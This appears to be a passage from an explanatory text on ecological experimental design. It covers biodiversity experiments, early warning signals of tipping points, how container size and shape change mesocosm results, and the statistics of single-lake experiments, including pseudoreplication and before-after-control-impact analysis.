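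Neither mixture in the table grows as much as species A alone, so A would be the best choice for someone who only wanted hay. Tilman and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, which is whether a mixture can outgrow the best single species. No mixture could if selection were the whole explanation, but a mixture of species that use different resources can. The growing effect of diversity at Cedar Creek is also hard to explain by selection alone, because selection can add nothing more once the best species has taken over a plot.

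Critics disagreed about whether selection counts as an objection. Some regarded it as an artefact of the design, while others saw it as a real reason to keep many species, since a meadow that loses species at random may lose its best one. Bulling answers that it depends on how species disappear from the ecosystem in question, which seems right.

### The experiments against wild vegetation

Species seldom disappear at random. Drought, grazing or fertilizer removes the ones that tolerate it least, so the survivors share certain traits. In a real meadow, the number of species therefore changes together with which species are present. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Biodiversity, Ecosystem Function, and Ecosystem Service Models* explains that choosing species at random let experimenters separate these two factors, and that both can matter equally.

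The experimenters also weeded the plots to keep each one at its planned number of species. They pulled up everything they had not sown, including plants that would have filled the gaps in mixtures with few species, which could exaggerate the harm from losing species. The plots were also only a few metres across, so they left out most of the variation in soil and slope across a landscape.

Malte Jochum and his colleagues tested the first criticism in 2020. They compared the plots at Cedar Creek and at a similar experiment in Jena, Germany, with real grasslands, then repeated the analysis using only the plots that resembled a real plant community. For 10 of the 12 relationships they examined, the effect of diversity did not change significantly. In their abstract, on the Jena Experiment's website, they call the conclusions of such experiments "generally robust" but acknowledge that the comparison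 gives no direct evidence about diversity in real grasslands.

Surveys of wild vegetation give that evidence, though they are harder to interpret. In 1997 David Wardle and his colleagues found that ecosystem processes on small islands were more closely related to environmental conditions than to plant diversity. Loreau showed with a model in 1998 that differences in conditions from place to place could hide a real effect of diversity. Emmett Duffy, Casey Godwin and Bradley Cardinale therefore collected only studies that had statistically separated the effects of diversity from those of environmental conditions. *Biodiversity effects in the wild are common* (2017) reports 133 estimates from 67 field studies. Growth increased with the number of species in a wide range of ecosystems. The increase was stronger than in the experiments, and comparable to or stronger than the effects of climate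 and nutrients.

Cardinale, Godwin and Duffy (2017) presented an earlier version of the analysis at a conference, using a larger set of 128 studies. As expected from Loreau's model, 67 percent of studies found a significant relationship when they did not allow for environmental conditions, compared with 81 percent of those that did. Diversity had a larger effect than climate in 52 percent of the studies and a larger effect than nutrients in 60 percent.

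These surveys can adjust only for conditions that researchers measured. A site slightly wetter than its neighbour might have both more species and more growth, and if nobody had measured moisture, the extra growth would look like an effect of diversity. The evidence that diversity matters more in nature than in experiments is therefore weaker than the evidence that it matters in both. Productivity has risen with the number of species at scales from a one-metre chamber to square-kilometre plots in Switzerland, where satellites measured it.

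### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Some ecosystems can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. A shallow lake, for example, may be clear and full of rooted plants, or cloudy with algae. If nutrients build up slowly, a clear lake can change little for years and then suddenly turn cloudy. The nutrient level above which the lake cannot stay clear is a tipping point. Reducing nutrients to just below that level may not bring the clear water back, so an early warning would be valuable.

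A population that needs a minimum number of members to survive also has a tipping point. Its size has two balance points. The population dies out below the lower one, grows toward the upper one when it is between them, and shrinks above the upper one because food runs short. As conditions worsen, the two points move closer together until they meet and vanish at the tipping point. The population then goes extinct whatever its size.

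Growth is zero at both balance points. When they are close together, growth in the narrow gap between them can only be slight, so a population knocked a little below the upper one climbs back slowly. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. If x is the distance from balance, and a fraction a of it remains each day, then

x(t+1) = a x(t)

When a is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to an eighth of its size in three days. When a is 0.9, the same shrinkage takes about 20 days. At the tipping point, a reaches 1 and the disturbance does not shrink.

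Nobody needs to disturb the population on purpose to see this, because weather and chance do so constantly. Adding a new random push each day gives

x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

Let V be the variance of x, the average of its squared distance from balance, and s² the variance of the daily noise. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, each day's variance equals the next day's, so V = a²V + s², and therefore

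V = s² / (1 − a²)

Moving a from 0.5 to 0.9 raises V about fourfold, from 1.33 s² to 5.26 s², even though the noise has not changed, because old disturbances are still there when new ones arrive and they add up. The correlation between one day and the next, called the autocorrelation, equals a, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Someone who knows nothing about a population's biology can in principle calculate both V and the autocorrelation from a long enough record of its size.

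### Water fleas, cyanobacteria and yeast

John Drake and Blaine Griffen made one of the first laboratory tests, published in 2010. They kept many separate populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, gradually cutting the food of some and feeding the others steadily. Unlike the steadily fed populations, those on declining food showed the signs of slowing down, up to 110 days, or about eight generations, before the point where they could no longer sustain themselves.

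Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, studied cyanobacteria under increasing light. Too much light damages the cells, but a dense population shades itself, so it can survive brightness that would kill a sparse one. As the researchers raised the light towards the critical level, the population recovered more and more slowly from small disturbances, and the autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations rose. They concluded that chance makes it impossible to predict when a collapse will come, and that these signals are better suited to ranking systems from resilient to fragile.

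Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that neither experiment had located its tipping point directly, and that the water fleas probably declined smoothly to extinction instead of shifting abruptly to another state. They set out to avoid both problems by using baker's yeast.

Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have split. Cells at medium density grow about 40 percent faster than cells at low density. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh sugar solution. Leaving the rest behind worked like a death rate. If they moved one part in 750, the yeast had to multiply 750-fold in a day, between nine and ten doublings, to keep its numbers steady.

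They started cultures at many densities for each of eight dilution rates, found both balance points, and watched them converge. At a dilution of 1 in 250, every culture survived. Between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,600, whether a culture survived depended on its starting density. At higher dilutions, all of them died. The team also gave some cultures one day of salty water. Those at low dilution recovered and those at higher dilution went extinct, although all had looked stable the day before.

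They then followed at least 46 copies at each dilution for five days:

| Measure | Far from the tipping point | Near it |
|---|---|---|
| Time over which fluctuations stay correlated | Under 2 days | Over a week |
| Standard deviation of density | | More than doubled |
| Standard deviation divided by average density | | More than 4 times as high |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so doubling it quadruples the variance, which is about the increase the formula gives when a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The last measure rose further because average density was also falling. Both measures of spread began to climb at a dilution of around 1 in 1,000, well below the dilution that caused collapse. A third proposed signal, skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are), showed no trend, and the team's simulations suggested that none should be expected. Nobody could have made this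 comparison with one lake, because there would not be 46 copies of it and its collapse would end the experiment.

### Bass in Peter Lake

Carpenter's team tested the idea on a whole lake from 2008 to 2010. After the earlier fish experiments, Peter Lake again had many small fish and few bass. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) report in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* that it held 39 adult bass at the start. They added 12 more in July 2008 and 15 in each of June and July 2009, to shift the food web slowly from dominance by small fish to dominance by bass. By late August 2009 the lake also held about 1,280 young bass. By August 2010 small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll had reached levels similar to those in the nearby reference lake, which had been full of bass throughout.

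The researchers had used a computer model of the lake to predict that warning signals would appear after the first addition and last until the new food web settled. Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes, and the team calculated each signal from the previous 28 days of data. In 2009 and the first half of 2010, the variance in Peter Lake was at times far above that in the reference lake, autocorrelation came close to 1, and recovery slowed almost to a stop. Skewness also changed in this lake. *Zooplankton provide early warning of a regime shift* (Pace, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reported signals in the zooplankton as well.

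Carpenter and colleagues describe the warning as coming more than a year before the transition was complete. But minnows and zooplankton were already declining when the signals were strong, so a manager watching the sensors would have learned that a change was already under way rather than still to come. The cause of the signals is also less certain than in the yeast. The team expected grazers and algae to cycle between boom and decline as the food web shifted, and such cycles raise the variance whether or not recovery has slowed.

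The researchers acknowledged that their conditions were favourable. They changed the lake slowly compared with the life cycle of plankton, measured it constantly and had a reference lake next door. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter said that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

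### Monitoring records from nine lakes

Most lakes are sampled weekly or monthly at best. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long records of this kind from nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Lake Kinneret in Israel and Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. They first looked for abrupt changes in each lake's algae and zooplankton with the marks of a true tipping point, such as two distinct states under the same conditions. Only four of the 18 cases, two for each lake, qualified. Several others changed abruptly, but a sudden change in the lake's surroundings could have been the cause, and slowing down would not precede that kind of shift.

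The team then tested how often each method correctly classified 44 records that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. The best method, which combines many species, was right 59 percent of the time with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly averages. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included 50 percent, the success rate of a coin toss. One standard single-species method was right only 29 percent of the time on yearly data. The researchers got these figures after choosing the data processing that suited the tipping lakes best.

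One version of EWSNet, a machine-learning program, detected 92 percent of the approaching tipping points in monthly data but raised false alarms for 80 percent of the other records. At those rates, 44 records approaching a tipping point and 242 others would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17 percent of the alarms would be correct, slightly more than the 15 percent of all records that were approaching a tipping point. A second version, trained on rescaled data, raised false alarms for 23 percent of the other records but detected only 12 percent of the tipping points.

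Monthly sampling may be part of the trouble. If the plankton recover as in the example above, a rise in a from 0.5 to 0.9 a day almost doubles the correlation between samples one day apart. The correlation between samples 30 days apart rises only from practically zero to 0.04 (0.9³⁰), so a monthly record would barely show the change. The variance would still rise, but that rise would have to stand out against seasonal changes and differences between years.

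Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list several ways an ecosystem can collapse without slowing down first. A severe storm can knock it into another state while it is still far from its tipping point, or conditions can change faster than it can follow. In some models, recovery speeds up before the transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall. The signals can also appear before gradual changes that are easy to reverse, as they probably did with the water fleas. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the signals as evidence that resilience is changing, not as forecasts of collapse.

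### General mechanisms and local quantities

The grassland plots and the yeast cultures both succeeded as tests of a mechanism that ought to work in many places, and their exact numbers did not need to carry over. The dilution of 1 in 1,600 applies to one yeast in one sugar solution and would be no use for managing a lake. But the pattern of larger and longer fluctuations as the system approached a new state did carry over to Peter Lake. Similarly, the factor of two between mixed and single-species plots is an average over many experiments, and it would be a poor estimate of how much hay a particular meadow would lose if three particular species disappeared.

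These experiments also contained the whole mechanism. Neighbouring plants compete for nitrate within a few square metres, and yeast cells share sugar within a flask. The bottle tests for carbon left out the process that mattered most.

A mechanism confirmed in a flask may still be absent from the ecosystem where someone wants to rely on it. The yeast experiment could show that populations with this kind of tipping point recover more slowly from disturbance as they approach it, but not how many lakes have such a tipping point. O'Brien and colleagues needed decades of records to estimate that, and they still called their classifications a "best guess".

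## How the size and shape of the container change the result

A bottle test and a lake experiment usually differ in duration, season and species as well as size, so comparing them seldom shows the effect of size alone. Running the same experiment in containers of different sizes and shapes is more direct.

### From four litres to a pond

*Moving on up* (2011) covers the widest range of sizes. In September 2008 Spivak, Vanni and Mette filled 48 containers at Miami University in Ohio with water from one pond. The smallest held 4 litres, and the largest were outdoor ponds of 500,000 litres. At 4, 20 and 1,000 litres the team used both a deep, narrow shape and a shallow, broad one with more surface for its volume, which made eight kinds of container in all. Three containers of each kind received a single dose of 750 micrograms of nitrogen and 75 of phosphorus per litre, and the other three received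 none.

Spivak and colleagues measured chlorophyll five times, ending on the seventh day. Their main result was that fertilized containers had, on average, about four times as much chlorophyll as unfertilized ones. From the second day on, nutrients accounted for 27 to 69 percent of the variation in chlorophyll, while volume accounted for at most 10 percent and shape for at most 7. They concluded that the results of small nutrient experiments probably apply to larger, more natural waters.

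The day of sampling mattered much more than the team had hoped. On the second and third days, algae responded more strongly in the deep, narrow containers, although the team had expected the opposite because shallow containers let in more light. By the fifth day the difference had disappeared. An experimenter who sampled only once could have concluded either that shape matters or that it does not, depending on the day.

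Volume also had more influence on the size of the response than the word "weak" suggests. The line that Spivak and colleagues fitted to their data is

ln(ratio) = 0.77 + 0.25 log₁₀(V)

where V is the volume in litres. It gives a 2.5-fold rise in chlorophyll at 4 litres and a ninefold rise at 500,000. The line explains only 23 percent of the variation, so these figures are rough, but a loose fit does not make the difference small. Anyone who wants to know whether algae will increase can ignore it. Someone who has to calculate how much they will increase cannot.

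Much of the difference came from the 4-litre vessels, the only size that differed clearly from the others. They were also the only ones kept indoors, in chambers set to 25 degrees with steady artificial light. The 20-litre containers stood outside in a water bath and averaged less than 21 degrees. The team varied the conditions on purpose, because published nutrient tests vary in the same way and a result that held across all these conditions would be more general. That is a sensible aim, but it leaves no way to tell whether the small vessels responded less because of their size or because they were indoors.

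Spivak and colleagues also looked at 359 freshwater experiments from the 2007 meta-analysis, in which the average response was about 3.5-fold, close to their own. But among vessels of less than a litre, smaller ones gave stronger responses, so very small bottles may overstate how much algae a lake would grow.

In 2012, Schindler dismissed scaling up from this experiment, writing that it had lasted seven days, included no measurements on a whole ecosystem, and ignored nitrogen fixation and recycling. The second point is a little harsh, since the largest containers were bigger than many natural ponds. Spivak and colleagues had also limited their claim to direct effects on algae in open water, over the time algae take to grow. But they also said their results support using mesocosms to find out which factors limit algae in larger waters. The experiment cannot support that, because every fertilized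 container received nitrogen and phosphorus together, making it impossible to tell which was in short supply, even for that week.

A direct effect on animals can also be similar in large and small containers. Paiva, Brennecke and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of aquatic enclosed experiments*, exposed two species of gammarid, a small shrimp-like crustacean, to simulated marine heatwaves. They used large outdoor tanks with a whole community of species, and small indoor containers with only the two gammarids. The heatwaves had the same effect in both. But one of the gammarids became more abundant in the large tanks, with or without a heatwave. They could not tell whether it benefited from the extra space or from the rest of the community.

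### Walls

A lake has almost no walls, and a jar has a great deal of wall for the water it holds. In a cylinder of radius r and depth z, the wall area divided by the volume is

2πrz / πr²z = 2/r = 4/d

where d is the diameter. The depth cancels, so only the width matters. Spivak's narrow 4-litre vessel was 0.15 metres wide and had about 27 square metres of wall per cubic metre of water. Her 5,000-litre tank, 2.24 metres wide, had 1.8. A round lake of five hectares would be about 250 metres across and have 0.016, even if its sides were vertical.

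If the film of algae and bacteria on each square metre of wall took up one milligram of phosphorus, the uptake would be 27 micrograms per litre of water in the 4-litre vessel, over a third of the dose that Spivak's team added. It would be 1.8 micrograms per litre in the 5,000-litre tank and 0.016 in the lake. The film takes time to grow, so it may not matter much in a seven-day test but may matter in a test of several weeks in the same vessel.

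Few experimenters clean the walls, according to Petersen, Kemp and colleagues (2003). Their computer model of wall growth suggested that cleaning tanks at least four metres wide twice a week would reduce the problem to an acceptable level. A tank four metres wide and filled one metre deep holds 12.6 cubic metres, more than seven times the volume of the median tank.

Even a very large enclosure has walls that keep things out. In Blelham Tarn, a small lake in the north of England, the algae inside a 10,000-cubic-metre enclosure slowly declined compared with those in the lake. Schindler explains that the wall had cut the enclosed algae off from the nutrients washing in from the land.

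Walls change the movement of the water too. Waves push against the sides of an enclosure hung in a lake, and in one case this left the water inside more mixed than the lake around it. Indoor tanks have no waves, so experimenters stir the water with paddles, discs or bubbles. Petersen and Kemp report that stronger mixing reduced the number of copepods, which are small crustaceans in the plankton, and reduced the number of jellyfish-like animals much more.

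### Fifteen tanks of five shapes

Comparing published experiments cannot show which of these differences matters, because experimenters tend to build tanks of the same shape, with a depth about 4.5 times the radius. A larger tank of that shape has less wall, less mud and less water surface for its volume, all at once. Petersen and colleagues separated them with the 15 tanks they built at the University of Maryland. The areas below follow from the volumes and depths they chose:

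| Tank | Volume (m³) | Depth (m) | Width (m) | Wall per m³ of water (m²) | Mud per m³ of water (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 11 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| E | 10 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Tanks A, C and E have the same depth, so they have different amounts of wall per litre of water but the same amount of mud per litre. B, C and D have the same shape. A and B hold the same volume, as do D and E. The team put ten centimetres of mud from Chesapeake Bay in each tank, filled it with estuary water, lit it for 12 hours a day and replaced a tenth of the water daily.

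The team first tested two predictions about depth. A tank receives light in proportion to its surface area and holds nutrients in proportion to its volume. If light limits the algae, a tank should produce the same amount per square metre however deep it is, so each cubic metre in a tank twice as deep should produce half as much. If nutrients limit the algae, each cubic metre should produce the same amount, so a deeper tank should produce more per square metre. Experiments of four to six weeks matched both predictions. When the team added a pulse of nutrients to tanks that were short of them, production temporarily shifted towards the pattern expected when light is the limit.

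Petersen and colleagues call this a fundamental effect of scale because it should occur in natural bays as well as in tanks. To check, they fitted the light formula to the tanks alone and then to the tanks and Chesapeake Bay sites together. The two fits were almost identical for both photosynthesis and zooplankton. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula predicts small values in deep water, so a measurement from the bay barely changes the fit. Photosynthesis in the Patuxent estuary, one of the natural sites, also lay some distance from the curve.

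Nitrogen recycling from the mud followed the same kind of curve in the tanks, but that curve predicted recycling in the bay poorly. The team suspected two causes. It had stirred the mud just before each experiment, which may have released extra nitrogen, and its paddles moved the water realistically in the middle of the tank but not at the bottom. Testing more tank sizes would not have exposed the error, because all the tanks would have had the same mud and the same kind of paddle.

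Petersen and colleagues call growth on the walls an artefact of enclosure, an effect that exists only because there is a container. They expected the walls' share of photosynthesis to fall in inverse proportion to the tank's radius. The share did fall in wider tanks, but not in that proportion, because each square metre of wall was more productive there. Perhaps more light or nutrients reached it. A correction based on geometry alone would therefore have been wrong.

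The container affected fish much more than it affected algae. The team stocked tanks C, D and E with bay anchovies at two fish per cubic metre, so a one-cubic-metre tank held only two of these schooling fish. Over 30 days the fish grew faster in tanks with less wall area relative to volume, but they grew as fast as wild anchovies in Chesapeake Bay only in the 10-cubic-metre tanks. A simulation suggested that fish feed less efficiently when they keep running into walls. In a second experiment of 74 days, the fish grew much more slowly in every tank. Petersen and colleagues think the fish ate zooplankton faster than it could recover, and conclude that their tanks are realistic for anchovies only at 10 cubic metres or more and for 30 days or less. The longer experiment also had twice as many fish per cubic metre, so crowding may explain some of the slower growth that they attribute to time.

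Results also varied less among replicates of the larger tanks, so an experimenter needs fewer of them. Spivak's team found no such trend in its chlorophyll measurements.

### What lies under the enclosure

The early enclosures at the Experimental Lakes Area gave different results from the lakes. Schindler blames his team's "early blunders" with the enclosures' size and shape. The enclosures needed layered water to grow blooms like those in the lakes.

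Levine and Schindler's *Modification of the N:P ratio in lakes by in situ processes* (1992) describes experiments from 1977 and 1978 that used clear plastic cylinders, ten metres wide, in two lakes. Some stood in two metres of water on mud or sand, one had a plastic floor, and others hung in deeper water with their open lower ends below the thermocline, the boundary between the warm and cold layers. All received phosphorus. Some also received plenty of nitrogen, while others received only two grams of it per gram of phosphorus, far less than the seven that algae need.

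Nitrogen fixation began only in the cylinders that hung above the thermocline. In the low-nitrogen cylinders standing on mud in Lake 303, the mud released about three times as much nitrogen as the fertilizer and rain supplied. This eased the algae's nitrogen shortage, so nitrogen-fixing species had little advantage. In a layered lake, most of the nitrogen from the mud would have stayed below the thermocline.

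The cylinders on sand gave different results again. At the low nitrogen dose, most of the added nutrients went into thick mats of algae on the bottom, so sampling only the water would have suggested that the fertilizer had little effect. The experiments lasted 10 to 12 weeks, and Levine and Schindler thought that nitrogen fixers might have become established in some of the other cylinders in a second summer.

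### Matching a ratio instead of a size

An experimenter can't make an enclosure as large as a lake but can often match the ratio that matters. For nitrogen from the mud, that ratio is the area of mud touching the upper layer of water divided by that layer's volume. Levine and Schindler calculated 0.625 square metres per cubic metre for shallow Lake 303 and 0.112 for the south basin of Lake 302, which is deeper and layered.

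A cylinder standing on mud in two metres of water has 0.5 square metres of mud per cubic metre of water. That makes it a fair model of Lake 303, but the ratio is four to five times that of Lake 302, and widening the cylinder would not change it. The Danish tanks, about one metre deep, had a ratio of about 1, roughly nine times that of Lake 302, which is another reason to expect them to behave like a shallow, mixed lake.

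Engineers have long used this approach, called dimensional analysis, to design scale models. Petersen and colleagues apply it to a tidal marsh, where groundwater seeps from the land to the open water. The flow through each square metre of marsh soil is

Q = k ΔH / L

where k measures how easily water passes through the soil, ΔH is the drop in height and L is the length of the marsh. If a fraction p of the soil is pore space, the water takes a time of

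pL / Q = pL² / (k ΔH)

to cross. A six-metre tank that keeps the full height of a 600-metre marsh has a slope 100 times as steep and a path 100 times as short, so water crosses it 10,000 times as fast. To restore the natural crossing time, the experimenter would need soil 10,000 times less permeable. Petersen and colleagues suggest finer sediment or partly permeable membranes, and they warn that either might distort the chemistry of the mud. In this case the calculation mainly shows how much the experimenter has to give up.

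A second example, anchovy feeding, worked better. In the bay, a school of anchovies eats heavily in a patch of plankton and moves on, whereas a few fish in a tank graze all the time. The team kept four fish per cubic metre in some tanks continuously. In others it added 14 per cubic metre and netted them out again, on a schedule that gave both sets the same average number of fish, about 3,000 fish-hours per cubic metre. Copepods were significantly scarcer where the fish stayed, apparently because the zooplankton in the other tanks recovered between visits. An experimenter who matched only the average number of fish in the bay would therefore have overstated the effect of the predators.

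Experimenters also need to match the rate of water exchange. Some experiments had found that extra nutrients harm underwater plants by feeding algae that grow on the leaves and shade them, while others had found little effect. Petersen and colleagues grew pondweed in tanks where the water was replaced between once and 12 times a day. When it was replaced slowly, the plants used up the nutrients, which limited the algae. When it was replaced quickly, the plants could not lower the nutrient concentration and the algae flourished. The earlier results may have differed because the experiments replaced water at different rates.

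Time can be measured in generations instead of days. The same team kept six tanks of marsh plants for five years. For the first two years the plants grew considerably faster than those in natural marshes, probably because the disturbed soil was rich in nutrients, and then slowed to a normal rate. (The number of plant species had no significant effect, unlike in the grassland experiments, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only six tanks.) Algae in the plankton tanks went through a similar boom and decline in a few weeks. The two growth curves looked alike when the team divided time by how long each group takes to replace itself, which is about three months for marsh plants and 1.4 days for algae. By that measure, Spivak's seven-day experiment lasted five turnovers. Five turnovers take marsh plants 15 months, and at that point the plants in the tanks were still growing unusually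 fast.

### Tadpoles in tanks and ponds

Skelly's 2002 experiment was partly meant to show how the container affects results. Crowding affected tadpoles in cattle tanks but not in mesh enclosures in ponds. Chalcraft and colleagues objected that the set-ups differed in much besides the container, and suggested how Skelly could have addressed each difference. He could have filled the tanks with pond water and pond litter, shaded them to match the ponds, and used solid enclosures to stop chemicals passing between groups.

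The least obvious difference between the tanks and the ponds was when they filled. Skelly filled the tanks on 1 and 2 April, after the ponds had already filled, and ended both experiments on 7 and 8 June. Leaves in the ponds therefore had more time to rot and release nutrients, and different algae and zooplankton may have become established there.

One of the two frogs, the spring peeper, was also a poor choice for those ponds. No wild peepers bred in them that year, and Skelly's earlier work had shown that peepers do badly in ponds that dry out. If the tadpoles grew poorly in the enclosures at any density, crowding could have done little further harm. Finally, neither set-up contained predators, and about 81 percent of the wood frog tadpoles survived in both. In a wild pond where only a few percent survive, density falls over the season, so the starting density could have a different effect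 there than in either experiment.

Skelly (2005) replied that much of the critique came from a disagreement about which hypothesis he had tested. He had set up each kind of container the way ecologists typically do, so his experiment is a reasonable comparison of two customary methods. It shows that the methods can give different answers, which matters to anyone choosing between them. But it cannot show how much of the difference came from the tank itself. A tank filled with pond water and pond leaves on the same day as the ponds would have largely settled that question.

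## What a single treated lake can show

Researchers working with tanks can give several of them the same treatment and see how much the results vary by chance. David Schindler's team had no replicate of Lake 227, and lakes change from year to year even when nobody treats them. Critics of whole-lake experiments therefore ask how anyone can tell that the treatment caused a change.

Researchers can find out whether one lake changed by more than its usual variation by measuring it repeatedly. They need evidence from other lakes to find out whether lakes in general respond the same way. Carpenter and colleagues blame much of the confusion over statistics on ecologists who do not make clear which question they are asking.

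### Many samples from one lake

Suppose researchers fertilize one lake, leave another alone and take 50 water samples from each. The fertilized lake has more chlorophyll, and a statistical test finds the difference too large to be chance. The test has shown only that the two lakes differ, which they would have done anyway. Chlorophyll in a lake's average sample varies with a variance of

L² + S²/m

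where L is the standard deviation among lakes, S is the standard deviation among samples from the same lake and m is the number of samples. If L is 3 and S is 2, taking 1,000 samples instead of ten cuts the second term from 0.4 to 0.004, but the first stays at 9. Fifty samples from one lake give no information about L.

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Researchers commit pseudoreplication when they test statistically for a treatment effect but count samples from one treated unit as separate treated units. He found the error in 27 percent of the 176 field experiments he examined, and in 48 percent of those that used such tests.

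His example is a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. An experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that does nothing to beetles, then counts the beetles in small squares. With 30 squares in each half, a standard test will give a significant result 16 percent of the time, although its nominal error rate is 5 percent. With 300 squares, the figure is about 86 percent, because counting more squares measures the difference between the halves more precisely. If the experimenter had sprayed small plots chosen at random across the field, the error rate would have stayed at 5 percent.

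Small experiments have the same problem when the replicates of one treatment share some other condition. Hurlbert imagines eight aquaria on a bench, with the pesticide DDT in the four on the left. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the right end for an afternoon. The fumes reduce photosynthesis in the untreated aquaria, and the experimenter concludes that DDT stimulates it.

He also criticized a programme that enclosed columns of seawater in large plastic bags and usually gave each treatment to only one bag, because its researchers considered the bags similar enough. When they treated four bags alike, the amount of algae on day 15 ranged from 457 to 2,290 in the same units, so two bags could differ fivefold without any difference in treatment.

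Hurlbert called experiments on single lakes "neither surprising nor bad". He praised Schindler's fertilization experiments and the tree felling at Hubbard Brook because the teams showed large effects convincingly with almost no statistical tests. He objected to tests that make an unreplicated comparison look more rigorous than it is.

### Before and after, with a reference lake

Researchers can do better than compare two lakes once. In a before-after-control-impact design, they measure the treated lake and a reference lake both before and after the treatment. Suppose they find these average amounts of chlorophyll, in micrograms per litre:

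| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated lake | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Reference lake | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6. The reference lake gained 2 without treatment, perhaps because of a warm summer, and the treated lake would presumably have gained about as much if left untreated. Without the reference lake, the researchers would have estimated 8. Without the earlier measurements, they would have compared 12 with 7 and estimated 5.

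Researchers sample the treated lake and an untreated reference lake many times before and after the treatment, and analyse the difference between the lakes on each date. Carpenter and colleagues credit Allan Stewart-Oaten and his co-workers with first pointing out the statistical possibilities of this design in 1986.

The estimate assumes that the difference between the lakes would have stayed the same without the treatment. Hurlbert had already rejected that assumption in 1984, in response to a similar design for testing the effect of waste discharged into a river. The true difference between two similar stretches of river, or two similar ponds, changes constantly. He thought the best anyone could do was publish clear graphs and tables.

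He also pointed out that the researchers have to choose how to measure the difference. If the treated lake had gone from 20 to 28 while the reference lake went from 5 to 7, subtraction would again give an effect of 6. But chlorophyll would have risen by 40 percent in both lakes, so comparing ratios would give no effect. If a warm summer raises chlorophyll in proportion to what is already there, the ratio is the better measure. Carpenter and colleagues analysed the logarithm of chlorophyll, which amounts to comparing ratios.

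### Shuffling the dates

In 1989 Carpenter and three co-workers proposed a way to judge whether such a change is larger than chance would produce, called randomized intervention analysis. Suppose that the researchers in the first example sampled both lakes on four dates before the treatment and four after. On each date they subtract the reference lake's chlorophyll from the treated lake's:

| | Differences | Average |
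|---|---|---|
| Before | −2, −1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| After | 3, 6, 4, 7 | 5 |

The average difference has risen by 6. They write the eight differences on cards, shuffle them, deal four into a "before" pile and four into an "after" pile, and recalculate the change. Of the 70 ways to deal the cards, only the real one gives a rise as large as 6, and only the same deal with the piles swapped gives a fall that large. A change of at least 6 in either direction therefore occurs in 2 of the 70 deals, or about 3 percent.

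With dozens of dates, there are too many possible deals to list, so a computer makes a thousand or more at random. The method does not assume that the measurements follow a bell curve. According to *Large-Scale Perturbations* (Carpenter, 1990), the method gives essentially the same conclusions as a t test, the standard test for a difference between two averages.

Shuffling treats the dates as interchangeable, but a bloom that is dense on Monday will probably still be dense on Tuesday. When samples resemble the ones before them, n samples are worth only about

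n (1 − a) / (1 + a)

independent ones, where a is the correlation between one sample and the next. If a is 0.9, thirty daily samples are worth about two. Thirty weekly samples from the same lake are worth about 11, because the correlation over a week is only 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Shuffling breaks up the long runs of high and low values that occur naturally, so it makes chance changes look smaller than they are and finds effects too often.

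Even with independent samples, the test cannot identify the cause of a change. A forest fire or fish die-off at the treated lake coinciding with the treatment would produce the same result. Chance events in the reference lake can also mislead researchers. In 1993, young bass appeared in Paul Lake and made its chlorophyll unusually variable, so subtracting Paul Lake's chlorophyll that year would have distorted the estimates for every lake compared with it.

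### How many lakes would be enough

Carpenter (1989), in *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments*, used simulations to estimate how many lakes an experiment would need for a t test to detect a change in photosynthesis after researchers altered the population of fish-eating fish. With five treated and five reference lakes, a tenfold change in the total weight of these fish, sustained for at least three to five years, gave a significant result in more than 80 percent of the simulated experiments. He warned that using two or three replicates, or a milder treatment, would carry a great risk of missing a real effect.

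The t test itself shows why two or three lakes are so few. The table gives the difference between treated and untreated lakes that an experiment needs for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, in standard deviations among lakes:

| Lakes in each group | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |

The same arithmetic applies to tanks, including the Danish ones, with four in a group.

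Carpenter concluded that pairs of lakes, one treated and one not, are often better than a small replicated experiment. He recommended running such pairs in many places and starting them in different years. In his 1990 paper he added that too few replicates can be worse than none if the experimenter takes a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The money for a second treated lake might be better spent on studying mechanisms in detail in the first.

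A cheaper option is to treat one lake and follow many reference lakes. Suppose chlorophyll in nine reference lakes rises by an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and rises by 8 in the treated lake. The test statistic is

t = (8 − 2) / (1.5 × √(1 + 1/9)) = 3.8

and a value that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments. This test does take account of variation among lakes. But it is less sensitive than an experiment with the same ten lakes split evenly, in which a difference only three fifths as large would give the same t. It also cannot show whether the treatment raised chlorophyll in general or made lakes more variable, with the treated one happening to land at the high end.

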